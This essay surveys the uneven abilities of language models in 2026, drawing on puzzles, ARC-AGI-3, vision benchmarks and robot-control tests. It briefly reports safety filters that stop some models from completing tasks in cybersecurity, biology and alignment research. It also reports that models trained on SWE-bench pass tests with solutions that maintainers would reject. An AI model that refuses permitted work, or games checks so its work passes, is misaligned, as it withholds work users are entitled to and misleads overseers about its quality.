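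The weakness seems to be separate from other abilities. The 2026 paper *Strong Memory, Weak Control* reports that language models usually exceed human norms on tests of working memory, but that a larger working memory was not associated with better control of attention or problem-solving. Reasoning models closed only part of the gap.

### Mathematics at the high end

In the same year, models helped settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, including the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Tests designed to stay difficult for years are no longer useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

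Ordinary office work has been harder for language models in some respects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. A person who could contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might also make a poor research assistant, but few employers would expect the reason to be a lack of competence.

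### A solver that fails on the easiest puzzles

Commercial language models are trained on too large a scale, and too secretly, for outsiders to trace a particular failure to its cause. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, therefore trained a small model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

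Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a sentence of tokens. The first 16 tokens describe the starting board, including the gap. Each later token names the tile that slides into the gap, until a full stop marks the end of the solution. A conventional program, the teacher, solved a million random boards, and the network learned to predict the next token in these solutions.

The network then solved 2,998 of 3,000 random boards, and on 2,996 it played exactly the moves the teacher would have played. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has about 10.5 trillion possible arrangements and the training examples covered roughly one in ten million.

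But when Bhatia gave the network a board that needed only one more move, it made several moves and then tried to slide a blocked tile. It did much the same with a board that was already solved, where the correct response was a full stop. In both cases, it had assigned its first mistake a probability of more than 97%.

Mistakes on easy boards barely affect the training loss because such boards are so rare. Most random boards take at least 30 moves to solve, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 or fewer, so a million training examples would probably include none. If the network's loss were 10 bits higher on every one of these easy boards, its average loss would rise by about 0.000003 bits per puzzle.

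Yet the network had encountered positions one move from the end, because every complete solution passes through one, and it had handled them correctly in nearly 3,000 tests. It had encountered them only after a long series of moves, never as a starting board. It had learned to continue the teacher's solutions, but not to recognise the same position without the moves that usually led to it. The networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes had a similar flaw, often treating the same intersection differently depending on how the route had reached it.

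A person learning the puzzle would master the easy boards first, as would a program that tries all short solutions before longer ones. The network is better at hard boards than easy ones because it learned by imitating examples that were nearly all hard. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably help. Replacing imitation with a reward for solving random boards would not necessarily help, since the network would still almost never start from an easy one.

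### Competing explanations

Bhatia's puzzle clearly illustrates the most common explanation for jaggedness, that models do well where they have had relevant practice. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, attributes jaggedness primarily to the training data. For example, the web is full of advice about the board game Dominion, and Claude can write persuasively about its strategy but plays it less well. Code is an exception, because a program on the web is the finished product of the task itself.

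No text contained the proofs of 2026, so practice alone does not explain them. A second explanation is that developers can train models furthest on tasks where a program can check the answers. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus points out that a computer can generate and verify as many mathematical facts as a developer wants, but nobody can verify a military strategy this way. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) similarly describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

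Even in software, automatic tests measure only part of what makes work good. Reed cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. A model trained to pass such tests can improve its score more than it improves at the job.

Verifiability cannot be the whole explanation either, because many of the tasks that models fail are easy to verify. A short program can score a Stroop test or check whether a puzzle is solved. A developer has to choose to train on such tasks, even though turning either one into a training exercise could take only an afternoon.

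Those decisions are a third source of unevenness, and they best explain the differences between companies, because developers draw on much the same public text and can all check mathematics and code automatically. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that nearly every generation of Claude has been stronger at software than expected from its overall score. By contrast, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields but described it as bad at software engineering.

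Reed sees this as fixing failures one at a time. In his example, an engineer at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, spends a week making one to correct a single failure in a leading model. If improvements in general ability were enough to remove such failures, developers would have less reason to pay for such environments.

Some models are deliberately restricted in certain fields, so a low score there does not show that a model lacks the ability. Kan and colleagues note that safety filters stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from completing certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, probably because its rivals refused more often.

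The last explanation is that models look uneven because we measure them against human abilities. As Goldfeder and colleagues argued about chess, human abilities are uneven too. Almost everyone can recognise a friend's face from the side, but hardly anyone can multiply two twelve-digit numbers mentally. If tests were based on what calculators do well, human intelligence would look jagged. The digit tests support this explanation, since people outperformed the models on three digits backwards and did much worse on nine forwards.

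This explains some of the surprise at jaggedness, but not every failure is a matter of perspective. The 15-puzzle network failed on boards that need fewer of the same moves it used elsewhere, and the Stroop models could name colours until a conflicting word appeared. Both are uneven within their own task, regardless of how people would do on it. Such cases matter most to anyone relying on a model, because a model that succeeds on the hard version of a task may still fail on the easy one.

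### Whether the gaps are closing

Some gaps have narrowed as developers worked on them. Claude models used to score well below their overall level in mathematics, but by May 2026 Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored within one point of it. Other gaps have narrowed as models grew. Hou and colleagues found that larger models were less easily distracted in the Stroop test. But when asked whether the current letter matched the one shown two steps earlier, even models with 27 billion weights or more said yes too often when it did not. Larger models were not consistently closer to people overall.

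A gap can also persist while both abilities improve quickly. METR found in 2025 that the length of tasks that models could manage was growing at similar rates in computer use and in software. If both lengths double every four months, a 64-fold gap stays 64-fold, but the weaker ability is only two years, or six doublings, behind. In late 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

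The same reasoning applies to the gap that Kapoor and his co-authors describe. Performance may be rising on both verifiable and open-ended tasks, but faster on the verifiable ones. The best score on Kan and colleagues' benchmark of professional tasks rose from 12% at its release on 1 November 2026 to 19.3% before the end of the month. That is rapid progress, but the best model still failed about four-fifths of the tasks.

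ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, shows how fast a gap between people and models can close. People could solve all of the games when the test came out in March 2026, while leading models scored under 1%. OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Scores depend partly on the software around the model. ARC Prize verified a perfect score for GPT-6.2 Astra with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but the same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

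A gap may close because general ability improved or because developers supplied the missing practice. To distinguish the two, Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not been trained for and seeing whether the scores follow the common factor. If they did, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders do not know what the models have been trained on. Researchers also tend to notice a new benchmark when the best models do badly on it, so the tests that become well known are a biased sample.

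## Images, space and physical action

Some of the widest remaining gaps between language models and people are in tasks that involve pictures, space or movement. LeCun expects such gaps, because text omits most of what a child learns by looking at things and handling them. But a model can also fail a visual task because it receives a poor version of the picture, or because it has had little training on such tasks.

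### How a picture becomes tokens

A language model takes in tokens, so another network has to convert a picture before the model can use it. Companies publish little about their leading models, but many open models share one design. Software resizes the picture and cuts it into small squares called patches. Cutting a picture of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 gives 80 × 80 = 6,400 patches. An image encoder, a network trained on pictures, turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also combines information across patches, so the numbers for a patch of fur reflect the ear beside it. A smaller network often merges each block of four patches and converts the result to the format the language model uses for words. The model then receives 1,600 image tokens alongside the question and processes both in the same way.

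Detail can disappear at each step. If the original photograph was 4,480 pixels wide, resizing cuts its width to a quarter, and a line three pixels wide becomes thinner than a single pixel. Merging leaves one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels. The encoder may also omit detail because of how it was trained. Many encoders learn by matching pictures to captions, and they can match a caption such as "two lines on a white background" without recording where the lines cross.

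In 2024, researchers showed leading models two bent lines and asked how many times they crossed. The lines never crossed more than twice, but the models often miscounted. Current models can read much finer detail, at least with tools. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports results on 161 questions about scientific images, which the models could enlarge and measure by running code. One image showed a gel, a sheet on which proteins have spread out by weight. The model had to find spot 22 and estimate the protein's weight from the scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image fourfold, looked at it and gave the right range. Grok 4.7 looked 20 times and answered wrongly, apparently because it measured the printed label instead of the faint spot.

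Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score, 64%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 63%. Models earned credit for a question only if they answered it correctly in all three attempts, so a model with an 86% chance of success on every attempt would score about 64%. The questions require scientific training, so the results do not show how models compare with ordinary people.

### What a picture implies

Models have more trouble with what a picture implies but does not show. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 288 questions about photographs and 234 about video clips. They rejected any question that a close-up would answer outright or that required specialist knowledge. Only 522 of the 3,466 draft questions passed three rounds of review, in which the reviewers had to agree on the answer.

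Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6% correctly. When the researchers removed the pictures, the model's score fell to 6.6%, so it was not simply guessing from the wording. The review process raises the human score because it excluded questions that people disagreed on, but this doesn't explain why models so often miss answers that people find obvious.

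*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, an AI company that helped build the test, includes a question about which way the wind is blowing in a photograph of a flag on a pole. The right answer is towards the camera, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered right to left across the picture in all three attempts. They seem to have mistaken the flag's direction on the flat image for its direction in space.

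Models do better at floor plans. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its interior. Scores range from 0 for a random plan to 1 for a perfect one. GPT-5.5, one of the leading models when the test came out in May 2026, scored 0.362. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 0.586, the same as people.

Half of that score depends on which rooms connect:

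overlap = connections in both plans / connections in either plan

If an apartment has eight connections and the model draws eight, six of them correct, the overlap is 6/10. Rotating or mirroring the plan doesn't lower the score, and the score doesn't measure room size. The best model has therefore matched people at working out how rooms connect, which is a more limited skill than judging distances. People drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments, so the tie is approximate.

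### Outlines without texture

People can recognise a cat from its silhouette, but image networks rely more on texture, such as fur. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) found that the networks it tested detected short stretches of edge but did not seem to represent an object's overall shape at all.

A study led by Biyu He of New York University, published in September 2026, suggests that the weakness is widespread. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the team separately altered the overall shape, inner parts and texture of familiar objects. When only the overall shape was available, people did better than all of the more than 200 networks. Voss describes networks that learn to label images and names no language model among them, so the result is evidence about image recognition and only indirectly about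 language models, whose encoders may or may not have the same weakness.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* compared people with five leading networks on pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another. The networks identified the object by its outline in 35% of trials, compared with 87% for people. The researchers had told people to go by the outline but gave the networks no such instruction. But even when either the outline or the surface counted as correct, the networks were right only about 61% of the time.

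According to Voss, He and colleagues consider the problem structural, not a matter of data or scale. Yet their leading explanation is that texture predicts the label so reliably in ordinary training images that networks have little need to learn shape. If so, different data might help. Voss mentions one possible remedy, training on three-dimensional models before adding texture, but nobody has measured how much this would help.

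### Games without instructions

Each puzzle in Chollet's original ARC set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports that AI systems mostly stayed below 20% until 2024. In 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules. The average person solved 60% of them, and ARC Prize now lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that the winning score in a yearly contest for programs that can run offline rose from 24% to 91% in one year.

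ARC Prize suspects that developers trained their models on many similar puzzles, whether deliberately or not. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisation's paper on its next test, reports that Gemini 3 correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. Because a program can check the answers, a developer could generate millions of puzzles and train on the solutions. A high score would then reflect practice more than the efficient learning that Chollet wanted to measure.

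ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept most of the games private.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. *Schema* (2026), which describes a system for playing the games, gives the formula:

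score = Σ l × min(1.15, (h/a)²) / Σ l

The upper sum covers the levels the player completes, and the lower sum covers all of them. Each level's weight is its number, l, while h is the number of actions people needed and a is the number the player took. Another rule stops quick play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21, so an agent that completed the first four levels with twice as many actions as people would score 10 × 1/4 / 21, or about 12%. One that completed all six with ten times as many actions would score 1%. The scores under 1% in March 2026 therefore show that models learned the games very inefficiently, but not that they could never win.

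On the standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% by September, and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% in November. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score came from the set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

### What the two set-ups measure

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the standard set-up lowered its models' scores. After every action, the software discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 grids of 4,096 cells at one character per cell. The adapted set-up keeps the reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

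ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the set-up mattered at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model could discover the rules of almost every game if it could keep its earlier thoughts. The standard set-up also tests whether it can write notes good enough to replace those thoughts. People kept their memories while they played, so the adapted set-up allows a closer comparison with them. ARC Prize still values the standard set-up because it treats every company's models alike, and because ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to manage under those conditions.

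Memory settings do not account for most of the progress since the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with its reasoning retained. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% under similar conditions, though on a different set of games. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It kept notes on objects, coordinates and rules in a compact notation it made up for each game.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes these notes as the kind of explicit world model he has long recommended, but considers it an open question how robust the ability is. ARC Prize itself does not consider the result proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

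According to OpenAI's account, the models received each grid as text, while people saw coloured squares. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests whether a model can reason about space and discover rules, but doesn't test its image encoder.

### Language models at the controls of robots

Developers usually train a robot's network on demonstrations. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how someone steers the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and the network learns to do the same. A general language model can instead use images from the robot's camera and write programs that move the robot.

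Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models in a simulation of the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

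GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. These chores require less reasoning than adding numbers but more skill in grasping objects and moving them into a confined space.

Robot-trained models no longer have a clear advantage over general ones. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks into one rating and puts GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of every model designed for robots. On a benchmark with real robots, however, the best language model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing. *Robot-Use Agents* also notes the long delays between a language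 model's commands, which are a particular problem when safety depends on quick reactions.

Performance on real robots is also rising quickly. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), reports tests in which the robotics company XDOF had models attempt 16 tasks 30 times each with a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed before. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

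How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how the two are connected. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. Some of a language model's apparent physical skill may therefore come from other software.

### Testing the encoder

Hou and colleagues found that conflicting colour words in the Stroop test confused models even when the test was entirely in text. This suggests that a poor encoder did not cause these failures, because if it had, models should do better when they get the same problem in words.

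*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games so that each state fitted into a short string of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro won all five in about as many steps as people needed. The rewritten games are not exact equivalents, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the large two-dimensional grid. The original games also reached the models as text, so an image encoder cannot have caused the difficulty. A language model receives the grid as a long sequence, in which vertically adjacent cells are 64 places apart.

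Games without a grid can still be hard for models. Battleday and colleagues built 70 text games with hidden rules. For each game, at least one person won on their first attempt. Claude Opus 5, the best model they tested on the full set, won 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when it knew the rules, so it had trouble discovering rules even when the games had no visual element. The human players were mostly puzzle enthusiasts, though, and an average person might have won far fewer games than Opus 5.

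A language model can even work better from pictures than from words. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a small test by the data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra picked out objects with a two-armed robot. It succeeded 90% of the time when it acted directly on camera images, but only 25% of the time when it chose from ready-made movements using written descriptions, although that task was simpler. The ready-made movements may have caused some of those failures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pictures.

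Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of errors to misreading something visible, 41% to missing something implied, and 5% to faulty reasoning. They then let models crop, enlarge and process the pictures for 388 of the questions. The table shows the number of errors of each kind across four combinations of model and software.

| Error | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Mistook an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
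| Missed a decisive clue | 154 | 110 |
| Misjudged size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misjudged which way something faced | 117 | 93 |
| Took overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 102 | 101 |

A closer look helped with most kinds of error, so some of the lost detail was recoverable, but it did not help with depth. Guo and colleagues reason that enlarging a flat image cannot restore a missing dimension. However, people judged depth correctly from the same images, so either the encoder discards the clues to depth or the language model fails to use them. Researchers could test this with probes like those that recovered the board position from Othello-GPT. If a probe could read depth from the encoder's output, that would show that the language model fails to use the information.

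### Missing practice

If models mainly lack practice, their scores should jump when developers supply it and lag on tasks that nobody has trained them on. Recent results in robot control fit this pattern. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. In the next three months, the leading model's odds of beating a fixed competitor on these tasks rose 21-fold.

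Better general ability could also have caused the jump, so Playground checked whether it was enough to explain it. Language models control robots by writing code, and in the past their robot control ratings closely followed their coding scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict. Playground's scale works like a chess rating, so this advantage multiplies the odds of beating a given rival by about nine. The advantage is still 362 points after also accounting for general intelligence scores. By contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was much better at coding than its predecessor but gained only 70 points in robot control.

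Playground concludes that some companies have trained their models specifically to use robots. This is the most likely explanation, though Playground concedes that public results cannot confirm it. Practice on related tasks may also have helped. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, notes that GPT-6 Astra was unusually good at three-dimensional modelling when OpenAI released it. Soon afterwards, an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm, and it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge by its fifth attempt.

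A lack of relevant training is a less certain explanation for the failures on Humanity's Sixth Sense. OpenAI's best score rose from 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 53.6% with GPT-6 Astra, two models released about two months apart. Nobody outside the company knows whether it trained Astra on similar questions or built a better model overall. More reasoning did not reliably help, since Astra's accuracy at inferring past events fell by 14 points when its reasoning effort was raised from high to the next level.

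### What the uneven pace means for LeCun's claim

None of these results directly tests whether prediction from text has a limit. Current models also learn from images, and many learn from video and trial and error, so neither their successes nor their failures show whether text alone is sufficient. A fair test would train models on equal amounts of data, with and without pictures, and give them the same spatial problems in words.

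LeCun also makes the broader claim that systems built on language models lack a usable world model and are helpless in the physical world. The strong form of this claim is now hard to maintain. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people, and GPT-6.2 Astra can tie a knot with two robot arms. A system that could not predict the effects of its actions would be unlikely to do either.

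The pattern of failures in Humanity's Sixth Sense does not closely match his account either. For 21 of the 25 models, the hardest questions were about people, such as why someone has stopped running after a bus. The average score was 24.4% on these and 34.1% on the rest. If physical experience were the main thing missing, questions about objects and space should have been the hardest. Text contains a great deal about human motives, so the models probably struggled to connect what they knew with what they saw.

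The slow progress on some tasks still gives LeCun's view some support. A child can put laundry in a machine after watching someone do it once or twice, but the models had five practice attempts each and never loaded a single item. They may need a lot of practice for each new chore, in which case they would learn more and more tasks without gaining a child's general grasp of objects.

The rate of progress on hard physical tasks should help settle this. Playground calculates that if the pace since September 2026 continues for a year, the best system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, in roughly three minutes each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. Rapid gains would be especially strong evidence if they extended to chores that no developer had trained the system to do.
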